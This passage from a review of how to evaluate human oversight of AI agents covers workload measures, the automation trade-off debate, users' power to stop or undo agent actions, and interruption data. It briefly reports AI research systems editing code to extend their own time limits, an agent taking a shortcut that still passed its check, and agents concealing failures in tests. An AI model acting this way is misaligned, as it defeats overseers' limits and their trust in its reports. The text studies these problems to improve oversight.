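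The weights are a crude measure of importance. *Weight watchers* points out that anyone whose comparisons are consistent gives their top scale a weight of 0.33, because it is chosen in five of the 15 pairs. The weight would be the same whether the user in the example thought time pressure mattered slightly more than mental demand or ten times more.

*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares 19 articles that used a set of cockpit-like laboratory tasks. Workload scores averaged 25.3 on easy versions of the tasks and 62.8 on hard ones, but they ranged from 10 to 56 on the easy versions and from 45 to 77 on the hard ones. A score of 50 could therefore come from an easy task in one laboratory and a hard one in another, so evaluators should compare interfaces on the same task with the same scoring.

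A total workload score can also mix up different problems. An agent that asks for permission every few seconds may frustrate its user without using much mental capacity. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, replaced the frustration and performance scales with emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance. Their statistical tests of whether the items measure a single underlying factor favoured the new version and suggested that physical demand might also need to be removed. An evaluator who keeps the original scales should at least report the six ratings separately.

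Ratings like these are harder to use in control rooms. Braarud (2021), in *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, examined whether NASA-TLX and SART, the self-rating of awareness, are valid for cognitively complex work with machines. Braarud and Pignoni (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators*, write that existing techniques all have difficulty determining the nature of excessive workload, which makes a control-room team perform worse. Part of the difficulty is that a rating at the end of an hour may not show two frantic minutes in the middle, when an agent's user is most likely to approve something unread.

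### Using a second task

Evaluators can also estimate workload from behaviour by measuring how well people do a second task, which should improve when the main task takes up less of their capacity. The arithmetic in the *Sidekick* experiment can serve as this second task, and the results showed no clear sign that catching more errors with Sidekick took much extra capacity.

A good score on the second task, such as arithmetic, can also mean that the participant neglected to watch the agent. The evaluator has to measure performance on both tasks and either tell participants which one matters more or set a penalty for errors in each.

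### The lumberjack hypothesis

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the lumberjack hypothesis, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, as a trade-off. According to the hypothesis, when automation works, more of it improves the combined performance of person and machine and lowers the person's workload. When it fails, performance suffers more at higher levels of automation because the person has lost situation awareness. In their example, a more automated version of a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but do more damage when it makes an error.

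"More automation" here means a higher degree of automation. The degree rises when the machine does more at any stage, or when it takes over later stages, such as deciding and acting, as well as earlier ones. An agent that picks a slot for the review has a higher degree of automation than one that only lists free slots. But researchers cannot rank every pair of designs this way. For example, they cannot rank an agent that compares all the diaries but suggests nothing against one that suggests a time but leaves most of the comparison to the user.

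In 2014 Linda Onnasch led a meta-analysis by the same research group. It pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by their results, recording a tie unless a difference was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when there is no consistent relationship. They then averaged tau across the experiments.

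| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All the signs are in the predicted direction, and the benefit to routine performance is well supported. But these numbers do not measure the size of the effects. An experiment with two conditions scores +1 for any statistically significant benefit, however small, and 0 for a large one that just misses significance.

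The evidence that more automation lowers workload is weaker than the hypothesis suggests. Six experiments found lower self-rated workload with more automation, four found no difference and two found strongly higher workload. The published p-value for the average is 0.056, but the published t-statistic (−1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11. On the second task, five of the eight experiments found no effect. For partly automated cars, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies find unsuitable levels of workload and others find about the same level as in manual driving.

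The awareness result has a different weakness. The researchers combined direct measures, such as SAGAT and SART, with errors they took as signs of lost awareness, such as following the automation's wrong advice. This is partly the circular reasoning that John Flach warned about, because the hypothesis then uses lost awareness to explain such errors.

### Where the costs begin

The meta-analysis also suggested a threshold between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. The calendar agent crosses it when it goes from showing who is free to choosing Tuesday. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of the threshold, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, far worse than the overall −0.34. The researchers suggested that people keep better track of a situation when they choose the actions themselves, much as they remember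 words better when they produce them.

The figure of −0.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her colleague Dietrich Manzey co-authored both.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper included in the meta-analysis, reports lower workload and higher awareness when a computer selected among the options. But people recovered less well from a failure when they had been removed from carrying out the task. Performance was also significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, which is relevant to designers who want users and agents to plan jointly. It is reasonable to look for problems at the threshold, but two experiments from one group are not enough evidence for a design rule.

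### The nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the pooled experiments provide little evidence about professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and showed no effect in two. Three measured awareness and found no effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a breakdown, and it also found no effect. The meta-analysis therefore had almost no data on which to base its finding that using experts made no difference to the trade-off.

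In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The crews carried out realistic test procedures using a computerised system with four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. Awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

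The pair had reanalysed data from 2002. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, report a large upward trend in awareness (a partial eta-squared of 0.30), but the overall test for a difference between the four conditions only just reached p = 0.05. The crews' own ratings, however, showed more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, which the lumberjack hypothesis predicts.

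The slides also describe a search for out-of-the-loop episodes in a 2009 simulator study, in which automation took a plant from cold start-up to half power and operators helped when something failed. Using performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews, the researchers identified 17 probable episodes for process experts to examine. They concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. Because the study was exploratory and many other factors changed at once, it gives their case some support but cannot prove it.

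### What had to fail

The defenders' most serious objection is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. In the simulator, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the crews' computerised procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues argue that a proper test needs the procedure system itself to disappear or make errors, such as suggesting a wrong step. A working system that helps crews deal with faults might well improve their handling of a stuck valve.

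They also dispute the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important different plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In the slides, Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by saying that it responded to changes in the scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. That makes it a usable measure of something, but asking whether the valve is open would be closer to Endsley's definition of awareness.

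The other three criticisms are easier to assess. With eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real loss of performance. It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. It also gave little weight to the crews' own ratings, the one result that supported the hypothesis. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call it an open issue whether the hypothesis applies there. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion.

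More experiments could settle much of this. The effects of expertise and realism are hard to separate because the studies with the most realistic simulators also tend to use professionals, but researchers could separate them by training students for months or giving experts a simplified task. Both sides want more research with professionals. They disagree more deeply about how to define failure, and more data won't help if one side counts a result as a test of the hypothesis and the other does not.

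In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) separates "elementary" automation failures from "systemic" ones. In an elementary failure, the automation produces missing or wrong output because of a programming error, broken hardware or a loss of power. Systemic failures include faulty sensors that give the automation wrong readings, automatic systems that work against each other, and automation that continues towards its goal without detecting a failed component, such as a stuck valve. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of automation that failed while working as designed.

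The term "systemic failure" fits much of what goes wrong with agents. When the calendar agent moves the rehearsal instead of the review, for example, no component has broken. But the same chart also lists operators' wrong mental models and inadequate training among the challenges that automation creates. If those also count as automation failures, then so does almost any mistake a user makes with an agent, which makes a hypothesis about failures very hard to test.

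The definition also affects how the 2014 figures apply to agents. The failure measure in the table covered only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the job by hand. For the calendar, that is like the agent going offline, which the user would probably notice and could easily fix. An agent that keeps working but does the wrong thing is worse. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice towards the awareness score, so neither the −0.34 nor the −0.90 measures how well people catch such errors.

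Users of office agents also fall between the two groups of participants. Like the students, most have had little training with the automation, but they know their own clients and diaries better than students know a laboratory task. The nuclear result shows that awareness need not fall as automation increases, but it would be optimistic to expect the same of an office user who has no crew or written procedure and is also trying to finish a report.

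### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim in their 2026 position paper, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that overseeing an agent requires attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, and that using agents weakens all three, so a person becomes less able to catch an agent's mistakes as the agent takes on more. Unlike the lumberjack hypothesis, which compares people under different degrees of automation, this argument also covers changes in the same person over months or years.

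Some of its premises rest on research into agents, and others on research into older automation or AI systems that only give advice or write text. The table shows the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for each premise.

| Premise | Older automation and other AI | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight is mentally demanding | Research on fast and slow reasoning | A study of developers supervising software agents |
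| Supervisors become passive and lose awareness | Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, and a study of boredom in people supervising unmanned vehicles | Developers who became "cognitively distant" from code they had to review |
| People accept wrong output | Experiments with decision aids | Developers who assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
| Skills fade with use | Bainbridge's paper, a study of endoscopists who had used AI, and a study of people writing essays with AI | Mostly personal accounts |
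| Training on careless approvals makes oversight worse | Studies of chatbots that agree too readily | Tests in which agents concealed failures |

The first premise is secure, since a user has to keep track of the plan, the agent's progress and the consequences of each approval. The second depends on the disputed question of whether automation reduces awareness. Endsley and Kiris's experiment, one of the 18 in the meta-analysis, shows a strong loss, but the nuclear crews did not show one. Developers' accounts of feeling distant from the code make a similar loss plausible with coding agents, but these accounts don't measure what developers know about the code.

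The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least direct support. The endoscopy research was observational and looked at AI in colonoscopy, a specialised medical skill. On essay writing, Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding of weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model. Neither shows that agent users get worse at spotting an agent's errors. The skill that might be lost also differs from job to job. A programmer may gradually lose the ability to follow complicated code. Someone who delegates their diary is unlikely to forget how to move a meeting, but may stop noticing which colleague never works on Tuesdays.

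The last premise is that training on user approvals could further reduce scrutiny. Companies often train language models on people's feedback. If tired users approve fluent plans without reading them and a company treats those approvals as success, it could train its agents to produce plans that are easy to skim. Users would then scrutinize future agents less, and their approvals would become even less reliable as feedback. Each step is possible, and Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. A company could break it by independently checking a sample of approved actions before using the approvals in training.

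One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. One reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is running. Another is that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply is good but doesn't rule out adaptation, because people could learn which of an agent's actions need checking, especially if they regularly see the results of their mistakes.

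One remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose is to have users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. The user would choose a day for the review before learning that the agent recommends Tuesday. This keeps the user involved on both sides of the meta-analysis's threshold, but it restores some of the work the agent was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

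They also suggest monitoring whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much. That pattern could mean that attention is declining, but a sensible user would also do this if the agent had become more reliable. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to give the same people equally difficult agent errors at the start and after several months, and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand.

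## The user's power to stop, change or undo an agent's actions

A user who has followed an agent and spotted a mistake may still be unable to do anything about it. The agent may already have sent the wrong email, or the user may not know whether "Stop" will also cancel four other emails that were correct. Evaluators therefore have to measure control separately from awareness.

### What control requires

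The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in debates about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that it still has no agreed definition. One definition they cite describes control as a person's capacity to make informed choices, in adequate time, that influence what an AI system does. They add that the choice has to change the outcome. A doctor who corrects an AI system's diagnosis has no control if the software keeps the original diagnosis.

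Suppose the calendar agent is about to send the new meeting time to the wrong client. The user controls that email only if five things are true:

1. The user has the authority to cancel it.
2. The user notices the wrong address.
3. Enough time remains to act.
4. The user knows what to do, such as whether "Pause" holds this email or only the steps after it.
5. The command takes effect.

A stop button doesn't help meet the second or third condition, and it doesn't guarantee the others. Employees, for example, may be reluctant to press it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, expects many employees to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages doing so.

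Users also have little control over an agent that can change the limits they set. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. The testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A user may have only a few seconds to stop an agent's action. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a computer-use agent playing a colour-matching game. The agent chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. A separate program monitoring the screen discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square. A person could use such a delay to intervene only if the interface announced the intended click when the delay began. This is one case, and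 other delays may be much shorter or longer.

People who work with agents want this power. Researchers at the software company SAP surveyed workshop participants about agents in business for *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026). They found that 86% required a human to be able to intervene, override or disengage the agent, and 95% wanted a human to confirm critical business decisions. A company could nominally meet the first requirement with a button that nobody can use in time. Passi and Singh warn that its users would then become "moral crumple zones", a term for people who are blamed for failures that others caused.

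### Before, during and after an action

Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated system, which then resumes its normal work. His example is the emergency braking system in trucks. Some drivers switch it off because it brakes unnecessarily when cars pull in front of them from a slip road, then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend it for a set time and signal when it was active again. This definition is too narrow for AI agents, since a user who permanently cancels a job has also intervened. But the truck example shows the danger of controls that leave a system in an unexpected state.

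His taxonomy has six levels, ordered by how much planning they require of the user. It covers both continuous processes, such as driving, and separate decisions, such as ordering stock. The examples in the table apply it to the calendar agent.

| Level | What the user does | Example with the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the work, which resumes later | Holds the emails until 2:00 |
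| 2 | Takes over, or changes one decision | Moves the review to Wednesday instead |
| 3 | Changes data or a rule for the current case | Marks a colleague as unavailable on Tuesday for this request |
| 4 | Changes a rule to see what happens | Rules out mornings to see which slots remain |
| 5 | Changes a rule for a limited set of future cases | Bans meetings before 10:00 for the next two weeks |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes and considers their side effects | Holds the meeting, room booking and travel until the client confirms |

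Herrmann derived the levels by analysis and did not test them on users. He argues that laboratory experiments are difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations, which researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting errors.

The levels also include little about timing, which determines what a user can still achieve. Level 5 applies before the agent acts, while the first three apply mostly during a job. None is mainly for repairing a finished action, although Herrmann separately requires intervention interfaces to let people reverse the effects of automation. Passi and Singh instead divide oversight by time into steering before the agent runs, monitoring during the run and auditing afterwards. They studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research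 tasks.

The laboratory debated how much to steer the agent by putting the scientific method in the prompt. A "maximal" prompt supplied intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble the answer. A "minimal" prompt let the agent choose its own method. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one used more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of a run. An office user faces a similar choice, because listing every colleague's working hours would prevent some mistakes but is work the user hoped to delegate.

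Even an expert may see no sign of an error while an agent is running. One task was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked a graph of the left and right legs, which should move alternately. This check catches gross errors quickly. But Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code then runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible, so someone looking at it would have no reason to press a pause button.

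Auditing can find errors that a check of the result misses. In another task, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was close to the group average, so the numbers fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

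Such a review can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was the names of two cities, but the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to reach it. Few users would read that much to check the answer.

These cases come from one laboratory, whose staff study agents professionally and mostly examine runs after they finish. The cases are good evidence that attentive specialists can miss errors, but not of how often this happens. They are also a strong reason not to treat the pause button as the main safeguard, because in both fly tasks the difficulty was finding the error.

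When a user finds an error after an agent has acted, the remedy depends on the type of action. *Task-State Governance* distinguishes three types. A reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, can be undone with no lasting effects. A compensatable action has lasting effects that a second action can offset, as when an agent sends a cancellation after a mistaken notification. An irreversible action, such as completing a payment, cannot be undone. The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. The paper gives a cancellation message as its example of compensation, but one of its experimental tasks treats a sent chat message as irreversible. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance what counts as a recovery.

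### Measuring an intervention

Intervention latency is the time between a problem becoming visible and the user giving a command. It means little unless compared with the time available before the agent acts. Subtracting the latency from the time available gives the user's margin. If the agent will send an email eight seconds after the problem becomes visible, a user who responds in five seconds has a margin of three seconds. If the agent sends it after two seconds, the margin is minus three, and the same response is too late to stop the email.

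*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) uses a similar measure. The researchers set a point at which a robot would fail and timed interventions relative to it. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or expert operators and relied on obvious cues, such as the robot stalling or nearing an obstacle. The paper describes the experts' later timing as more strategic, but timing alone can't establish that, because an early intervention might either prevent damage or interrupt a robot that was about to recover. The scenario also explained more of the variation in timing than expertise did, so evaluators should compare interfaces on the same scenarios.

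A quick intervention can still be the wrong one. Suppose the calendar agent has chosen the right day but addressed one of its five emails to the wrong client. The user pauses it in time, then types "Use Wednesday instead". The latency is good, but the command doesn't fix the recipient. An evaluator can score correctness by comparing the state the user's command would produce with the state the task requires.

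Side effects should be scored separately. If the user presses "Stop" to keep an email from reaching the wrong client and the agent abandons all five emails, the four correct recipients also miss the message. The automated benchmark in *Task-State Governance* checks protected facts, whether the latest instruction took effect, and whether anything remains from an instruction it replaced.

Completeness of recovery is the share of the damage that the user manages to repair. If the agent moves the wrong meeting, releases its room and emails three people, restoring the calendar entry repairs one of five effects. This count treats all effects as equal, so an evaluator should report separately any that matter more, such as an email that revealed confidential information.

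### How many users act in time

A simple calculation can combine the time available with the chance of noticing a problem. Suppose a problem appears on the screen eight seconds before the agent takes an irreversible step, and 60% of users notice it. Those users' response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 seconds, so most respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. The logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

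The share of noticing users who respond within eight seconds is

Φ(ln(8 ÷ 5) ÷ 0.5) = Φ(0.94) ≈ 0.83,

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Multiplying by the 60% who notice gives 0.60 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50. About half of users intervene in time.

| Design | Users who notice | Noticing users who respond in time | All users who respond in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 seconds | 60% | 83% | 50% |
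| Two more seconds | 60% | 92% | 55% |
| Better detection | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| Both changes | 90% | 92% | 83% |
| Original, but "Stop" takes 2 seconds to work | 60% | 64% | 39% |

Here a clearer warning helps far more than a longer delay. Even with unlimited time, at most 60% of users could stop the action in the original design, because the other 40% never notice the warning. A slow stop command also does considerable harm. If it takes two seconds to work, users have to press it within six seconds for it to take effect within eight.

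The priorities change when the agent is faster. If users have only two seconds, about 2% would act in time. Raising the detection rate to 90% would increase this only to 3%, while adding two seconds would increase it to 20%. A designer therefore needs to know how much time users have before choosing between a better warning and a longer delay.

The calculation assumes that users who notice the warning respond equally quickly in every design. A clearer warning would probably also make them respond faster, while a vague one might make them hesitate. The calculation also counts any response as a success. If one response in ten is the wrong command, the original 50% falls to about 45%.

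### The TaskVM study

*Task-State Governance* tests whether a different interface gives people more control when the agent's behavior is kept the same. The comparison interface has a chat panel beside a view of the agent's screen. The new one, TaskVM, shows the values the user wants, the facts that must stay the same and what the applications currently display. Users can edit the desired values, pause the agent, save checkpoints and roll back to them.

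The 37 participants were mostly students and researchers, with an average age of about 25. Of the 35 who described their experience, 14 had never used a computer-use agent or had tried one only once or twice. Everyone did three tasks with each interface, 19 starting with TaskVM and 18 with the chat interface.

The researchers replayed real runs recorded in a set of simulated applications rather than using a live agent, so that the agent made the same moves and errors at the same points with either interface. When a participant intervened, the system matched the command to one of several prepared continuations. If none fitted, an operator steered the participant back to the script.

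Each task included an event that called for a response. In one, participants told the agent to like a social media post about an overtime meeting, and the experimenter then told them the target was now a post about inflation. The feed also contained a similar post as a decoy. In another, the agent messaged a contact that a weekly meeting had moved. After the message was sent, the experimenter asked for it to be undone. In other tasks, something in an application changed while the agent was using it.

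Some trials also included three multiple-choice questions about the state of the system, such as which changes had taken effect and which goal now applied. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before answering. In other trials, the researchers scored the participant's intervention against a result set in advance, once at the scripted intervention point and again at the end. Participants rated each interface after finishing their three tasks with it.

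| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how to stop or redirect the system, from 1 to 7 | 5.68 | 4.43 |
| Average of four ratings of control, from 1 to 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Correct answers about the system's state | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Successful interventions at the scripted point | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Successful interventions at the end | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 seconds | 65.7 seconds |
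| Participants who used rollback | 11 | 2 |

On the question about stopping and redirecting, 23 people rated TaskVM higher and 7 rated the chat interface higher. But these ratings measure how much control people felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had.

The results for the questions about system state are suggestive at best. Confidence was almost identical, at 70.4% with TaskVM and 70.8% with chat. Participants got all three questions right in 57.1% of the rated sets with TaskVM and 45.0% with chat, so they were less overconfident with TaskVM. However, only eight people answered questions with both interfaces. Three did better with TaskVM, two with chat, and three did equally well.

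The equal intervention rates don't show that TaskVM made people feel more powerful without making them more effective. Participants were not controlling a live agent, so the scores could not show whether one interface would have been better at getting a real agent to follow instructions. The experimenter also announced many of the changes, which removed much of the need to notice problems, so the study was unlikely to detect whether an interface helped people notice them.

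The sample was also small, with 35 scored interventions for each interface, at most one per person. Taken at face value, the 95% interval for the difference in success at the end runs from about −32 to 32 percentage points, which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

The individual results raise a further doubt. By the end, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface had been unrelated to success with the other, about nine people would have succeeded with both, and the chance of nobody doing so would have been roughly one in a billion.

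The paper attributes the pattern to differences in how individuals intervened. That explanation is hard to accept, because people who are good at intervening should tend to succeed both times. Something in the schedule, such as which task the researchers scored with each interface, probably decided many of the outcomes. If so, the rates may be equal because the schedule was balanced, and they provide almost no evidence about the interfaces. The paper uses the rates only to check that neither interface offered easier opportunities to intervene, and warns against inferring that the two would perform equally well with a live agent.

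Rollback use is more informative about what people want. Participants used rollback 17 times with TaskVM, including 13 times outside the two tasks that asked for an undo, and four times with chat. This shows that people will try a recovery control when they can see one, but it can't show that recovery works, because the study used a replay.

The paper's automated benchmark does test that, using live agents. TaskVM stopped where it should in all 36 trials. It restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for this, while two ordinary agents failed in all eight of theirs. Those agents had no restore function, so their failure is unsurprising, but TaskVM's two failures show that a visible rollback button may not restore the earlier state. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler of the two ordinary agents.

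One of its mechanisms handles commands that arrive while the agent is still deciding what to do. Each revision by the user starts a new numbered period, and the system discards any action the agent proposed in an earlier one. If the user changes Tuesday to Wednesday, a delayed click on Tuesday can't go through. The mechanism can't take back a click the system has already sent.

Median intervention times were over a minute, although the interventions were often corrections that required some thought. Few agents will wait that long unless told to. A sensible interface would let people pause the agent with one quick action and work out the correction afterwards, and an evaluator should time the two steps separately.

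### What interruptions show in everyday use

Experiments like this one give participants a problem to deal with. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examines how people used the company's Claude Code in their own work. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

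Anthropic suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a plausible explanation for how both figures could rise. The Decoder, an AI news site, emphasised that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

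There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people discovered the setting. The comparison may also involve different kinds of people, since anyone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually heavy user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most individual and team plans now default to a mode that no longer relies on manual review, so new users may behave quite differently from those in the February data.

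Users interrupted for different reasons, and only some of the interruptions are evidence that a user caught an error. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves.

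The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to seek approval. These stops can help a user who isn't watching, because the agent brings the decision to them. But they depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. An agent that is wrongly confident about which meeting to move won't stop to ask, and Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

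An interruption rate therefore can't distinguish good supervision from a poor agent. Imagine three users who each interrupt nine turns in 100:

| | Turns that go wrong | Errors interrupted | Needless interruptions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good supervision of a fairly reliable agent | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor supervision of an unreliable agent | 30 | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Nervous supervision of a very reliable agent | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

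The rate is 9% in every row, although the second user misses 21 errors and the third interrupts seven times unnecessarily. To tell the users apart, an evaluator has to know which turns needed an intervention, and that requires checking a sample of the turns nobody interrupted.

Either a fall or a rise in human interventions can be read as a good sign. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Experienced customers interrupted more often, which Anthropic took as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but only the employee figures come with a measure of whether the work succeeded.

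Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected 400 runs in which 20 people worked with a web agent. They measured how often people intervened, how many steps they took themselves, how late in the task they did so and whether they handed control back. On average, people took 1.6 of 8.7 steps on ten standard tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 on tasks they chose themselves.

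Guo and colleagues sorted the 20 participants into four groups: those who rarely intervened, those who stepped in late and finished the job alone, those who alternated frequently with the agent, and those who made brief corrections and returned control. With so few participants, the groups describe this sample better than they classify users in general. They still show why it matters whether a user returns control to the agent. A user who fixes one field and lets the agent continue is using its help differently from one who gives up on it, but each counts as one intervention.

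People stepped in to correct errors, express preferences, and help the agent past obstacles such as drop-down menus and the puzzles websites use to block bots. A rise in interventions could therefore mean that more websites have added such puzzles.

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would intervene, so that an agent could ask for help at that point. Users rated agents with this feature 36.8% more useful. But the training data record when people did intervene, which may not be when they should have. If users consistently overlook a wrong recipient, an agent relying on a perfect prediction of their behaviour will send the email without asking for help.

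## The feeling of control and how it differs from real control

The TaskVM ratings measured how much control users felt, which is separate from whether their commands work. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an outcome through one's own action. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found that human-computer interaction research uses "agency" for both this experience and a person's material influence, so a claim that an interface "increases agency" could mean either.

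The experience of control has two parts, a feeling of agency and a judgement of agency. The feeling is immediate and mostly unnoticed. Someone who flicks a light switch doesn't wonder who turned on the light, and may notice the feeling only when the light fails to come on. The judgement comes later, when the person thinks back and decides who or what caused the outcome. A user who presses "Approve" and sees the button change colour probably has the feeling. If they later learn that the client received a confusing email, they have to make a judgement about whether they caused it.

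Psychologists disagree about where the sense of agency comes from. One theory is that the brain predicts the sensory results of a movement and compares them with the actual results. Another is that people infer their own agency when an event matches what they intended. Under the first theory, users should feel little agency over an email that an agent sends ten minutes after their request, because the email is not the direct result of any movement. Under the second, they could feel agency if the email is what they wanted.

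### Measuring the feeling through time

People barely notice the feeling of control and can't easily report it, so researchers often measure it indirectly. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, found that people perceived their voluntary movements as happening later than the actual time, and the effects of those movements as happening earlier. The action and its effect therefore seemed closer together in time, which researchers call intentional binding. With involuntary movements, the two seemed further apart.

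One way to measure binding uses a Libet clock, a small on-screen dial whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. Participants press a button that causes a beep, then report where the hand was when they pressed the button or heard the beep. They also do trials with only a press or only a beep, because people misread the clock even without the pairing.

Suppose someone reports the press 5 milliseconds (ms) early when nothing follows it and 10 ms late when it causes a beep. The reported time of the press has shifted 15 ms towards the beep. If they report a lone beep 10 ms late and a beep they caused 20 ms early, the reported time of the beep has shifted 30 ms towards the press. Adding the two shifts gives a total binding of 45 ms.

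*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) measured intentional binding, which is how much closer together in time people perceive an action and its result to be than they really were. Among 18 people, binding averaged 43 ms when they pressed a button on a keypad and 109 ms when they tapped their own arm. Both actions caused the same beep after the same 250 ms, so participants had equal control over it. If binding measures felt control, participants felt more than twice as much control when they tapped their arm.

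Interval estimation is quicker and does not require people to watch a clock. Participants estimate the time between an action and its effect, and the researcher subtracts the true time from the estimate. If the true gap is 400 ms and the participant says 350, the error is −50 ms. A more negative average error means more binding. But people are poor judges of such short times, so the method is better for comparing two conditions than for deciding whether someone felt in control in one of them.

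### When the machine does more

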